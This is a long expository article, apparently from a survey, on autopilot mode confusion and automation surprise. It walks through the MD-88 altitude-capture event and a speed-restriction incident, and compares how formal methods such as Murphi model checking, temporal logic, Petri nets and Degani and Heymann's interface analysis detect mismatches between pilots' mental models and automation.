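More recent reviews are larger, but they depend just as much on how their cases were selected. *Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025) examined 496 incidents from the same US database. Hörhager notes that pilots mostly rate automation favourably and that accident rates are falling, but that automation can add to a pilot's mental workload in critical situations. Perez Gago (2025) used official investigation reports from 2000 to 2024 to study how pilots respond when a system malfunctions, an approach that misses conflicts in which everything worked as designed.

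Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed reports of surprises from the US database and found a wide range of triggers, including the automation and its displays, other aircraft systems, weather and air traffic control. Inappropriate pilot actions contributed to a large proportion of the events. Trippe and Mauro conclude that no single measure could prevent surprises in general, but that a combination of better training, displays and coordination with controllers might help.

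Reports of this kind can show that a type of event happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported or how many flights met the same conditions without trouble. Accident counts also depend on how the analyst assigns causes. When an Asiana Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013, US investigators listed the crew's mismanagement of the descent and the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control among the probable causes. They listed as a contributing factor the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which the manufacturer's documents and the airline's training had described inadequately. Based on the same report, one analyst could count this accident as pilot error and another as a problem with automation.

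## The MD-88 that climbed through its assigned altitude

Incident reports seldom give the exact order in which a crew pressed buttons and an autopilot changed modes, but a flight simulator can record both to a fraction of a second. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of two related airliners, the DC-9 and its more automated successor, the MD-88. In five cases, an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center described one of them in a 1995 paper named after the captain's remark, "Oops, it didn't arm." Several groups have since modelled the same few seconds in different ways, so we can compare their findings and the assumptions each method required.

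### The event

Rushby retells the event from Palmer's paper. The crew had broken off an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, and selected vertical speed mode with a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. The autothrottle was set to hold 256 knots. Just above 4,000 feet, the captain called for the flaps and slats to be retracted and then, with altitude capture still armed, pressed the button for indicated airspeed mode, which holds a set airspeed.

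Three seconds later, the autopilot switched to capture mode because the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet to begin levelling off. On the flight mode annunciator, "ALT" disappeared from the armed-mode window and "ALT CAP" appeared in the pitch-mode window. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode, with no mode armed to stop the climb.

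The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," said the captain, who then pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeated "altitude". At 4,000 feet per minute, climbing 500 feet takes seven and a half seconds, so the captain must have reacted within a few seconds. According to New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree*, the whole incident lasted less than 20 seconds, and Palmer considered how crews averted disaster an important part of such incidents.

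The captain's explanation was wrong. Capture had armed, and the autopilot had already started to level off when the turn of the wheel cancelled it.

Nobody can read a display and react to it in a tenth of a second. According to an outline of the incident titled *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the captain wanted a less abrupt level-off, looked at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the annunciator, and was already reaching for the wheel when the mode changed. (A setting of 4,000 feet per minute would make the level-off gentler only if the aircraft was already climbing faster than that.) The captain had therefore checked the annunciator, as pilots are supposed to, but too early to see the change.

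The same thing has happened to other crews, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe it as the subject of many reports to the confidential US database. The MD-88's extra automation also did not clearly help its crews in general. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* reports an experiment in which volunteer airline pilots flew simulators of the MD-88 and the less automated DC-9. It found mostly small differences between the crews, and those it did find favoured the DC-9.

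### Why the same action had two effects

A pilot might reasonably think that the MD-88 autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and that capture determines whether the climb has a limit. In this view, once capture is armed, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the set altitude or the pilot cancels it. This view is accurate for most of a climb. For example, when the captain changed from vertical speed to indicated airspeed just above 4,000 feet, the aircraft climbed differently, but capture stayed armed.

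*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) represents this mental model as a state machine with three states: altitude hold, capture active and capture not active. The actual autopilot needs four, because capture can be active in two ways. It may be armed and waiting, or the autopilot may be in ALT CAP and already levelling off. Entering ALT CAP disarms capture, so from then on only the pitch mode keeps the aircraft from climbing past its target.

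To compare the two machines, Rushby and colleagues merge the autopilot's two capture states into one. When the pilot chooses vertical speed or indicated airspeed in the merged state, the autopilot stays there if capture is armed but goes to "capture not active" if it is in ALT CAP. The pilot's machine lacks the second transition, so a pilot who thinks in three states has no reason to expect that turning the wheel will sometimes cancel the capture.

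### Rushby's model

Rushby turned this comparison into a program for Murφ, a model-checking tool from Stanford University. The model has three variables. `pitch_mode` can be `vert_speed`, `ias` (indicated airspeed), `alt_cap` or `alt_hold`. `capture_armed` is true when the autopilot's capture is armed, and `ideal_capture` is true when capture is on in the pilot's mental model.

Six rules change the variables. The four with names in capitals are pilot actions, and the other two are events in the flight.

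| Rule | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| VSPD | `pitch_mode` becomes `vert_speed` | None |
| IAS | `pitch_mode` becomes `ias` | None |
| HLD | `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_hold` | None |
| ALT CAPTURE | `capture_armed` switches between true and false | `ideal_capture` switches too |
| near | If capture is armed, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_cap` and `capture_armed` becomes false | None |
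| arrived | If capture is armed or the mode is `alt_cap`, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_hold` and `capture_armed` becomes false | `ideal_capture` becomes false |

The model contains no altitudes, speeds or times. VSPD stands for any action that selects vertical speed mode, whether the pilot presses a button or turns the wheel. The "near" rule doesn't change the mental model because a pilot who thinks of capture as one continuous process doesn't need to know when the aircraft starts to level off.

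The invariant relates the pilot's idea of capture to the autopilot's two ways of carrying it out:

`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

The invariant holds only if both sides are true or both are false. It fails if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off but the autopilot is not set to do so, or if the autopilot is set to level off but the pilot thinks capture is off.

At the start, the pitch mode is vertical speed and both capture variables are false. Three events are enough to break the invariant.

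| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | Right side of the invariant | `ideal_capture` | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `vert_speed` | False | False | False | Holds |
| ALT CAPTURE | `vert_speed` | True | True | True | Holds |
| near | `alt_cap` | False | True | True | Holds |
| VSPD | `vert_speed` | False | False | True | Broken |

After "near", capture is no longer armed, but the invariant still holds because the autopilot is in ALT CAP and is levelling the aircraft off. VSPD then takes the autopilot out of ALT CAP without rearming capture, so the aircraft will not level off as the pilot still expects.

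Murφ found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. The captain's timing doesn't affect the result, since the wheel would still have cancelled the capture if the captain had waited five seconds after the change to ALT CAP. The invariant also breaks if the last event is IAS or HLD. HLD holds the aircraft at its present altitude, so it is dangerous only if the pilot later resumes the climb and relies on the capture to end it.

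Palmer also modelled the event in Murφ, representing the pilot, autopilot and aircraft together (*Murphi busts an altitude*, 1999). Palmer tested the model against the requirement that pilots should know what the automation will do in the near future. The requirement failed for the same sequence of events recorded in the simulator. Palmer then used the model to explore changes to the mode logic and pilots' procedures.

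### Repairs and the surprises they left

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already analysed the event and proposed a repair, which Rushby translated into the Murφ model. The repaired autopilot keeps capture armed while the aircraft levels off and disarms it only on entering altitude hold, so the aircraft still stops at 5,000 feet if the pilot turns the vertical speed wheel during the level-off.

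When Rushby ran the search again, it found that ALT CAPTURE followed by HLD also broke the invariant. The repair made every entry into altitude hold disarm capture, including one that the pilot made on the way up. A pilot might arm capture for 5,000 feet, press altitude hold at 3,000 because of traffic, and then resume the climb. The aircraft would climb past 5,000, although the pilot never cancelled the capture and expects it to stop there. The repair would have prevented the event in the simulator but allowed another sequence to produce the same result. According to Rushby, Leveson and Palmer's own specification has the same problem, which they had not reported.

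Rushby considered several ways of handling this and chose to let altitude hold suspend the capture without disarming it. A third search then found a mismatch in the opposite direction. The pilot arms capture, the autopilot enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the ALT button again to cancel. This disarms capture, but the autopilot stays in ALT CAP and continues levelling off, while the pilot expects the aircraft to keep climbing.

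For simplicity, Rushby made the ALT button do nothing during ALT CAP. A fourth search found no errors.

| Version of the autopilot | Sequence that breaks the invariant | Pilot expects | Autopilot's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm, near, vertical speed | Capture on | No capture |
| Capture armed until altitude hold | Arm, altitude hold | Capture on | No capture |
| Altitude hold only suspends capture | Arm, near, ALT button again | Capture off | Levelling off |
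| ALT button ignored during ALT CAP | None | Matches the autopilot | Matches the pilot |

The final version has seven reachable states. In six of them, the pitch mode is vertical speed, indicated airspeed or altitude hold, each with capture armed or not. The seventh is ALT CAP with capture armed. Murφ fired all six rules in each state, except the ALT button rule in ALT CAP, for a total of 41 firings.

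The last repair also changed the modelled pilot, because the ALT CAPTURE rule updates both the autopilot and the mental model. When Rushby disabled the rule during ALT CAP, both updates stopped. The pilot in the final model therefore knows that pressing the button during the level-off has no effect, even though the mental model did not originally include ALT CAP. A pilot who didn't know this would press the button, believe the capture was off, and be surprised when the aircraft levelled off. In the 1997 list's terms, the disabled button is an operator authority limit, and the invariant holds only because the model assumes that the pilot has learned about it.

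Turning the wheel can cause a similar problem. In the final version, turning it during the level-off puts the autopilot in vertical speed mode with capture still armed. But the aircraft is still near its target, so the "near" rule can fire again and immediately return the autopilot to ALT CAP. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might make the modes "ping-pong" in this way and that the designers might have to add a delay. The search does not detect the problem, because capture remains on for both the pilot and the autopilot throughout. The invariant covers only whether the aircraft will stop, not whether the autopilot follows the pilot's commands in the meantime.

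Some current autopilots work differently. In Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)*, activating vertical speed or indicated airspeed mode automatically arms capture, provided the pilot has selected an altitude. Under this rule, the captain's turn of the wheel would have armed the capture again. A pilot who wants to abandon the level-off then has to do more than choose a new rate of climb.

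### A forgetful pilot and a warning light

In these searches the pilot never forgets whether capture is on. Rushby relaxes this assumption with a rule named "whoops", which can reverse `ideal_capture` at any moment, as if the pilot had misremembered. The invariant then fails in many ways.

Rushby next adds a light that is on exactly when capture is armed. Before every action, the pilot looks at the light and corrects their mental model to match. Rushby also changes the test so that the pilot and autopilot only have to agree immediately after each pilot action, since a pilot who is briefly mistaken but doesn't touch anything comes to no harm. With the repaired autopilot, Murφ finds no errors. Rushby concludes that the design holds no surprises for a forgetful pilot who follows the light, or for a pilot who never forgets.

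This conclusion depends on the rules treating reading the light and acting on it as a single step, so that no other event can come between them. Under that assumption, a light would have prevented the surprise even with the original autopilot, because the captain would have seen that capture was no longer armed and known that turning the wheel would start an unlimited climb. In the simulator, however, the mode changed after the captain looked at the annunciator and before the captain's hand reached the wheel.

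If looking and acting are separate steps, the original logic and the repaired logic give different results.

| Step | Pilot's belief | Original autopilot | Repaired autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot looks at the light | Capture on | Capture armed | Capture armed |
| Aircraft gets near its target | Capture on | ALT CAP, capture disarmed | ALT CAP, capture armed |
| Pilot turns the wheel | Capture on | Vertical speed, no capture | Vertical speed, capture armed |

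With the original logic, the aircraft climbs through 5,000 feet even though the light is correct every time the pilot looks at it. Changing the mode logic is therefore a stronger remedy for this event than improving the display, because the repaired logic stops the climb at 5,000 feet even when the pilot's information is a moment out of date.

### Whether a plausible mental model is enough

Analysts can't observe a pilot's mental model directly, and different pilots may have different ones. Rushby argues that this doesn't matter when the aim is to find designs that are likely to cause errors. The analyst then needs only one belief that pilots could reasonably hold and a sequence of events in which the autopilot's behavior contradicts it. Knowing what every pilot believes would be necessary only to prove that a design never surprises anyone. The belief can come from a training manual, from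 human factors specialists, or from a simple requirement, such as that a button should switch something on and off. Rushby and colleagues add that a generic model is more useful here than one particular pilot's, which would give information only about that pilot.

The argument is good as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". If an airline teaches its pilots that changing the vertical speed during ALT CAP cancels the capture, an analyst who assumes they don't know this has found a gap in a pilot's memory more than a fault in the autopilot. Rushby allows for both possibilities, since either better training or a better design can remedy a mismatch.

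The captain's remark is some evidence that the assumed model was realistic, though it is only one remark by one pilot, made in a hurry. Someone who knew that the wheel could cancel a capture in progress would have had an obvious explanation when the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. The captain instead concluded that capture had never armed, as one would expect from someone who thinks of capture as a single process that is either on or off.

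Rushby could make a stronger case against the autopilot in the 1989 climb towards 27,000 feet, because the result there did not depend on choosing the right mental model. In the first of the two models he tried, which is based on what usually happens, an autopilot in capture mode flies to whatever altitude the pilot sets. A pilot with this model is surprised only when the aircraft keeps climbing or descending without limit instead of levelling off. The second model comes from the training manual, which says that turning the altitude dial during capture returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode. With that model, the only surprises occur when the aircraft levels off and the pilot expects it to continue. No compromise between the two models can work, because the cockpit does not display the altitude at which capture began.

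On the MD-88's annunciator, "ALT" disappeared and "ALT CAP" appeared, so a pilot who knew the rule and had time to read the display could have predicted the climb. The case against the MD-88's logic therefore depends more on what pilots actually believe than on what the display showed.

It also depends on how closely the specification matches the real autopilot. Rushby writes of having "no idea" whether the specification accurately represents the autopilot of a DC-9 or an MD-88, and presents it only as an illustration of the method. The sequence that cancels the capture matches what happened in the simulator, but the surprise with the second press of the ALT button follows from Rushby's decision to model the button as an on-off switch. Leveson and Palmer modelled a button that the pilot pushes in and pulls out. Rushby suspects that their version has a similar problem, because the button could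 be left in a position that no longer matches the autopilot's state, but settling this would require details of the aircraft. Rushby has published the Murφ files, so anyone who has those details can correct the rules and repeat the searches.

The model is also small. Rushby's versions have between 7 and 14 states, and the actual aircraft offers many more combinations. In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, a report for NASA, Hutchins notes that the MD-88 operations manual lists four ways to climb, which involve eleven configurations of modes. Rushby expects the method to work on larger models, since engineers routinely use the same tools on hardware designs with tens of millions of states. He also suggests using it to measure complexity. If even the simplest mental model a pilot could use to keep track of an autopilot has many states, the autopilot may be too complicated for people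 to operate reliably.

### Searching by hand and with temporal logic

Leveson and Palmer described the autopilot's externally visible behaviour in a formal notation that engineers and pilots could read. They then searched the description, without a model checker, for features that tend to cause mistakes. Campos and Harrison (2001) report in *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* that the notation used tables of conditions joined by "and" and "or", and that the search concentrated on indirect mode changes. Leveson and Palmer found the automatic change to ALT CAP this way, along with its confusing effect on the armed capture.

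They could find the indirect change without a mental model, but needed one to explain why it mattered, since most changes to a capture mode are harmless. Rodriguez and colleagues, including Leveson, later wrote that the case study had taught them that the formal specification was not enough to identify such errors, and that they had to add a simple model of how the pilot sees the software. They attribute the event to a flaw in the software's requirements, meaning what the designers asked for rather than how the programmers implemented it.

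Leveson and Palmer described the pilot as believing that arming capture eventually causes the aircraft to reach the altitude and hold it. This belief can be written in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen at some or all points in the future. Rushby advises against doing so here because the statement needs an exception for pilots who cancel the capture themselves, which is awkward to express. The statement also refers to the aircraft's altitude, so the model has to include the aircraft's motion as well as the modes.

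Campos and Harrison did it anyway. Their model of the MD-88's control panel has six altitudes, numbered 0 to 5, and three climb rates: down, level and up. Setting the altitude dial arms capture, as it did in the simulator, and the autopilot enters ALT CAP within two units of the target. They wrote the pilot's expectation as

AG((altitude < target and capture armed) → AF(mode = altitude hold and altitude = target)).

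AG means "at every point in every possible run", and AF means "eventually, on every run from this point". The formula means that whenever the aircraft is below its target with capture armed, it must eventually reach the target and hold it.

The model checker found a counterexample in which the pilot keeps switching between climbing and descending forever, so the aircraft never reaches its target altitude. Rushby had this sort of exception in mind. Campos and Harrison therefore revised the formula to allow for a pilot who starts a descent. The next counterexample was the simulator event that Palmer had reported, in which the pilot selects vertical speed during ALT CAP and the aircraft climbs past its target.

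Campos and Harrison consider their approach more flexible than Rushby's, which they say was built around the known sequence of events. They started from an ordinary use of the panel and let the tool find the problem. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because Rushby's rules do not contain the sequence either, and Murφ had to search for it. Campos and Harrison also took their description of the autopilot from Palmer's paper, and they acknowledge that the influence of hindsight is hard to avoid. A better test of these methods is whether they find problems that nobody had reported. Rushby's search came closest when it found the fault in Leveson and Palmer's repair.

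Campos and Harrison point out a weakness in the formula, which requires only that the aircraft eventually holds the right altitude. An aircraft that climbed to 5,500 feet and then returned to 5,000 would satisfy it, even though the analysis is about the danger of such a climb into another aircraft's airspace.

### The Petri net

Pizziol and colleagues modelled the event again in 2012, this time without a mental model. Their Petri net represents the pilot's actions and the autopilot's modes. Tokens mark the current pitch mode and whether capture is armed, and each transition belongs to either the pilot or the autopilot.

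| Event | Caused by | Capture | Pitch mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets target altitude and vertical speed | Pilot | Armed | Vertical speed |
| Selects indicated airspeed | Pilot | Armed | Indicated airspeed |
| Begins to level off near the target | Autopilot | Not armed | ALT CAP |
| Selects vertical speed | Pilot | Not armed | Vertical speed |
| Aircraft reaches the target altitude | Flight | Not armed | Vertical speed |

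The last event should move the autopilot to altitude hold. This requires a token in either the place for armed capture or the place for ALT CAP. The autopilot removed the token from armed capture when it began to level off, and the pilot removed the one from ALT CAP by selecting vertical speed. Both places are empty when the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet, so no transition can fire. Pizziol and colleagues call the event lost, and the autopilot's side of the net is blocked. They classify the case as a knowledge conflict because neither agent's actions were properly explained to the other.

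The net shows how two reasonable actions combined to remove the level-off. The autopilot disarmed altitude capture because it was already carrying it out, and the pilot changed the vertical speed to adjust the climb. The dead transition marks the conflict without requiring assumptions about what the captain believed.

But the Petri net cannot distinguish a surprise from a deliberate change of plan. Suppose a controller had cleared the aircraft to a higher altitude during the level-off, and the captain had turned the wheel to abandon the capture. The tokens would have moved in the same way and the "target altitude" event would still have been lost, but the aircraft would have done what the captain wanted. Calling the blocked net a conflict therefore requires assuming that the pilot still meant to stop at 5,000 feet, which the clearance and the captain's remark support in this case. Rushby's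 model includes the corresponding assumption in `ideal_capture`, where a reader can see and change it, whereas an analyst using the Petri net has to supply it when interpreting the result.

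## The climb that broke a speed restriction

When the MD-88's captain adjusted the rate of climb, the change also cancelled the level-off. Asaf Degani, a human factors researcher who worked at NASA, describes a similar incident in his book *Taming HAL*, in which a crew selected a climb and unintentionally set a new speed as well. Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann developed a method for finding such problems on paper, and later a way to work out the minimum information a display must show to prevent them.

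### The incident

Chicago Boyz's *When Humans and Robots Communicate*, a blog post about the book, retells the incident. An airliner was climbing to 11,000 feet in vertical navigation, a mode in which the flight management system supplies the target speed. The system had calculated that 300 knots was the most efficient speed. A controller told the crew to slow to 240 knots because of traffic ahead, and the copilot dialled 240 into the control panel, overriding the calculated speed. At 11,000 feet the autopilot levelled the aircraft off, changed to altitude hold and kept the speed at 240 knots.

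The controller then cleared the crew to 14,000 feet. The copilot re-engaged vertical navigation and set the new altitude, and the aircraft began to climb. A little later the captain noticed that it was also accelerating. It had almost reached 300 knots, which broke the controller's speed restriction.

| Event | Vertical mode | Source of the speed target | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb begins | Vertical navigation | Flight management system | 300 knots |
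| Copilot dials a speed | Vertical navigation | Control panel | 240 knots |
| Aircraft levels off | Altitude hold | Control panel | 240 knots |
| Copilot re-engages vertical navigation | Vertical navigation | Flight management system | 300 knots |

Selecting vertical navigation always made the flight management system the source of the speed target, even if the pilot had already dialled in a speed. In the terms of the 1997 list, this was an unintended side effect. The rule makes some sense because a pilot who selects vertical navigation usually wants the planned speed, and a speed left over from an old restriction would slow the aircraft for no reason, but it fails when the restriction is still in force.

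According to Chicago Boyz, Degani considered the pilots well trained. They knew how the automation chose its speed target, but the interface was so unintuitive that they had effectively forgotten this by the start of the second climb. Degani found a similar trap in a blood-pressure monitor. When anaesthetists changed how often it took a reading, the monitor also went into an idle mode until somebody pressed "start", which nobody did. The display kept showing the last reading, which was high, so the anaesthetists went on giving drugs to lower the patient's blood pressure when it was by then very low.

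Trippe and Mauro found 27 unexpected speed changes among 234 pilot-reported automation surprises from 2012. A controller's instruction often comes first, as it did here. Pilots' own actions set off 140 of the surprises, and in 73 of those the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction.

### Running the two models together

In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (2000), Degani, Heymann and colleagues first model the machine as a state machine that includes its automatic mode changes. They then define the pilot's task by dividing the machine's states into groups that the pilot must be able to tell apart. For an altitude task, one group might contain the states in which the aircraft will level off at the set altitude, and another those in which it will not. The pilot doesn't have to follow changes within a group.

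The user model is a second state machine that represents what the pilot knows. Degani and colleagues derive it from manuals and training material, and its events are limited to what the display reveals. The pilot sees some of the machine's events individually, sees others only in masked form, where several different events look the same on the display, and doesn't see the rest.

The analyst then runs the two models together, much as Rushby did with the MD-88. Suppose an event takes the machine from state q to q′ while the user model is in state p. If the display shows the event, alone or masked, the user model must have a matching transition to some state p′, and the pair (q, p) becomes (q′, p′). If the display shows nothing, the user model stays in p and the pair becomes (q′, p).

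Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, name two kinds of pair that reveal a fault. In an error state, the machine and the user model are in different groups, so the pilot is wrong about something that matters for the task. In a blocking state, the machine can make a displayed transition that the user model does not contain, as would happen if a manual left out the autopilot's automatic change to altitude hold. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, list another kind from Degani and Heymann's work, the augmenting state, in which the user model contains a transition that the machine cannot make. This happens when a pilot expects a button to work but pressing it has no effect.

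A simplified version of the speed incident needs only four machine states. The pilot's task is to know which speed the automation is targeting. The annunciator is assumed to show only the vertical mode. In the table, the "computed" speed comes from the flight management system and the "dialled" speed from the panel.

| Machine state | Pilot dials a speed | Aircraft levels off | Pilot selects vertical navigation |
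|---|---|---|---|
| A: vertical navigation, computed speed | B | C | A |
| B: vertical navigation, dialled speed | B | D | A |
| C: altitude hold, computed speed | D | – | A |
| D: altitude hold, dialled speed | D | – | A |

The user model has the same four states and differs only in the last column. The pilot expects a dialled speed to stay in force, so selecting vertical navigation leads from B or D to B. The search reaches six of the sixteen possible pairs, which are written with the machine's state first.

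| Pair | Pilot dials a speed | Aircraft levels off | Pilot selects vertical navigation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | (B, B) | (C, C) | (A, A) | Agree |
| (B, B) | (B, B) | (D, D) | (A, B) | Agree |
| (C, C) | (D, D) | – | (A, A) | Agree |
| (D, D) | (D, D) | – | (A, B) | Agree |
| (A, B) | (B, B) | (C, D) | (A, B) | Error state |
| (C, D) | (D, D) | – | (A, B) | Error state |

The crew's path runs from (A, A) through (B, B) and (D, D) to (A, B), where the machine targets 300 knots and the pilot expects 240. Another level-off would not correct the mistake, because it leads to (C, D), the other error state. Dialling the speed again would correct it from either state, which suggests a simple procedure for crews under a speed restriction.

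But this table describes a pilot with the wrong rule, and by Degani's account these pilots had learned the right one. If the analyst copies the user model from an accurate manual, selecting vertical navigation takes both models to A, and the search finds no error state. The analyst would then have approved the design that misled this crew. To find the problem, the analyst has to try a second user model with the rule that pilots fall back on when they are busy, which isn't in any manual.

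### One annunciation for two behaviours

A manual can also be wrong or too coarse. Degani and colleagues applied their method to the autopilot involved in the 1989 climb towards 27,000 feet. They worked out the autopilot's behaviour in many simulator sessions and took the user model from the manufacturer's training manuals. The task was to know at every moment whether the aircraft would eventually capture the altitude set on the panel.

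This autopilot has two behaviours called "Vertical Speed". In both, the aircraft climbs or descends at the chosen rate, but in the first it levels off as it nears the set altitude, while in the second it continues without any limit. The pilot can switch the autopilot from the first to the second by turning the altitude dial to a value the aircraft has already passed, and the annunciator reads "Vertical Speed" before and after the switch.

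A pilot can still work out which behaviour is active by comparing the aircraft's altitude with the altitude set in the window. If a climbing aircraft is already above that altitude, it will not level off there. Degani and colleagues write that many pilots are unaware of this and have been surprised when the aircraft failed to level off.

During capture, even that comparison fails, because the outcome then depends on the hidden altitude at which capture began. The pilot cannot learn a fixed figure for it either. Capture begins when

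e + v|v| / (2 N g) = 0,

where e is the aircraft's altitude minus the set altitude, v is the vertical speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and N is the strength of the level-off manoeuvre as a fraction of g. If N is 0.03, an aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet per minute begins to level off about 140 feet below its target. At 2,000 feet per minute it begins about 575 feet below, and at 4,000 about 2,300 feet below. Doubling the rate of climb makes the distance four times as long, so the critical altitude is different on almost every climb.

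The machine model has twelve kinds of event. The display and manual present five of them individually and combine the other seven into two masked groups, leaving seven kinds in all. One of these groups causes the problem in the 1989 climb. To the pilot, every turn of the altitude dial during capture is the same event, but in the combined model it has two possible outcomes. Degani and colleagues call the user model inadequate whenever what the pilot perceives as one event can have different outcomes for the task. They found the same kind of ambiguity when the pilot moves the vertical speed wheel while the autopilot is holding an altitude.

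They also describe a trap that would exist even if the manual were correct. In a mode called Change Level, the pilot can set the altitude dial above or below the aircraft's current altitude and be sure that the aircraft will level off at the new setting. Once the autopilot has automatically switched to capture mode, the same turn of the dial puts it in vertical speed mode, and the aircraft may not level off.

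The fault occurs on more than one aircraft. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes an autopilot whose annunciator shows "THRUST || VS" both for behaviours that capture the assigned altitude and for behaviours that fly away from it. The paper defines a behaviour by the autopilot's targets for altitude, speed and vertical speed, and by how it controls pitch and thrust. The altitude target can be the one in the panel window, the current altitude or none. The speed target can come from the panel, the current speed, or the aircraft's upper or lower limit. A mode name that leaves out the source of a target is bound to cover several behaviours, and the speed incident depended on that kind of detail.

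Sherry and colleagues built a web-based trainer to teach pilots the difference. Labels on a simulated control panel show what each knob would do at that moment, and the trainer also displays the name of the active behaviour. The labels gradually disappear during training because the real cockpit has none. They planned to test the trainer against ordinary manuals with airline pilots. Even if it works, pilots would have to remember information that the designers could have put on the display.

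### Working out what the display must show

Displaying the machine's entire state would avoid every ambiguity, but pilots couldn't use such a display. Heymann and Degani therefore look for the smallest display and manual with which a pilot can still do the task. Their procedure starts with the groups of states in the task and checks whether each event takes all the states in a group to the same next group. If it doesn't, the display has to distinguish between those states, so the procedure splits the group. It then repeats the check with the new groups until no event is ambiguous. Degani and colleagues call this interface resolution.

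In the four-state speed example, the task puts A and C in one group, with the computed speed, and B and D in the other, with the dialled speed. These groups need no splitting, because dialling a speed always leads to the dialled group, selecting vertical navigation always leads to the computed group, and levelling off never changes the group. A display with two indications, "computed speed" and "dialled speed", is therefore enough for this task. The assumed annunciator also had two indications, but it divided the states by vertical mode, so the pilot could not use it to tell A from B.

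Heymann and Degani illustrate splitting with a vehicle transmission. The driver uses a lever to select one of three speeds, Low, Medium or High, and the transmission shifts automatically among eight internal settings. Low contains three of these, L1, L2 and L3. Pushing the lever up from L1 or L2 selects Medium, but pushing it up from L3 selects High. A display that shows only Low, Medium or High shows the current speed correctly, but the driver can't predict which speed pushing the lever up from Low will select. The procedure therefore splits Low into two groups, one with L1 and L2 and one with L3. L1 and L2 stay together because the driver doesn't need to tell them apart.

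The display is adequate only if the list of tasks is complete. In the speed example, the two indications do not show whether the aircraft is climbing or level, because the task did not require it. If the pilot also has to know that, the procedure returns all four states, with no reduction. If the designer forgets a task, the display will omit the information for it, and the procedure will still produce a proof that the display is adequate.

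Combéfis and Pecheur later proposed a related test called full control, which replaces the groups of states with what the operator can do and observe. They divide events into commands, which the operator gives, and observations, which the system produces. A mental model allows full control if, after every sequence of events that the system and the model can both follow, two conditions hold:

commands available in the system = commands available in the model

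observations possible in the system ⊆ observations expected in the model

The test requires the operator to know exactly which commands are available, but the operator may expect observations that never occur. In the speed incident, the copilot's commands were all available. The test fails on observations, because the aircraft could accelerate and the copilot's model included only a steady 240 knots. Combéfis and Pecheur also developed a way to generate a small model that passes the test if the system is predictable enough.

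### Confusion as a failed refinement

Bredereke and Lankenau also allow an operator to expect more than happens. They observe that researchers had written about mode confusion for years without defining it rigorously. They base their own definition on refinement, the relation in computer science between a specification and a program that implements it. They treat the operator's expectation as the specification and the machine's behaviour, as the operator perceives it, as the implementation. Mode confusion occurs when the implementation does not meet the specification in a way that affects safety. If the mismatch does not affect safety, they call it only an automation surprise.

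Their definition relies on two ideas. A trace is a sequence of events that a system can perform. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse afterwards. If P is the perceived machine and S the operator's expectation, then P refines S when

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

This means the machine does nothing the operator thought impossible and never fails to do what the operator thought certain. Comparing traces alone would not be enough, because a machine that did nothing would pass.

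The second climb in the speed incident shows how the definition works. Suppose a pilot selects vertical navigation after dialling 240 knots.

| Pilot expects | Aircraft | Condition broken | Mode confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 knots | Accelerates to 300 | Traces | Yes |
| 300 knots | Accelerates to 300 | None | No |
| Either, without knowing which | Accelerates to 300 | None | No |
| 300 knots | Does not accelerate | Failures | Yes |

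Bredereke and Lankenau disagree with earlier work mainly about the pilot who expects either speed. Degani and Heymann require the user model to stay synchronized with the machine, so they would reject a design that left the pilot unsure which speed to expect. Bredereke and Lankenau consider this stricter than necessary, because people who know they can't predict what will happen cannot be surprised by it. They concede that keeping several possibilities in mind is tiring and can lead to mistakes, and they recommend that designers avoid it. The stricter test seems more useful for judging a cockpit, because a pilot who doesn't know whether the next button will break a speed restriction may not be confused, but can comply with the controller only by luck.

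The definition also leads to a classification by cause. An operator may have wrong knowledge of the machine, leave out something important when simplifying that knowledge for the task, fail to perceive an event, or make a slip in applying a correct model. If Degani is right that the crew in the speed incident knew the rule, they fit the last category, and better manuals would do little to help them.

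Bredereke and Lankenau tested their approach on a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user controls it with a joystick. They interviewed an experienced user, Lankenau himself, to build a mental model, and compared it with a model of the wheelchair. A search of the two models together covered about 100,000 states and found two problems they had not known about. In one, Lankenau wrongly believed that the steering always straightened when the wheelchair stopped, which could matter when turning away from a nearby obstacle. They corrected Lankenau's knowledge rather than changing the wheelchair. After similar corrections, the search found no more confusions, but this result holds only for Lankenau, and only as long as he remembers all the corrections.

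Such models of people are the weak point of all these methods. Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that engineers can model a machine because they design it, but a model of its operator has to account for psychological and social factors that are hard to formalise.

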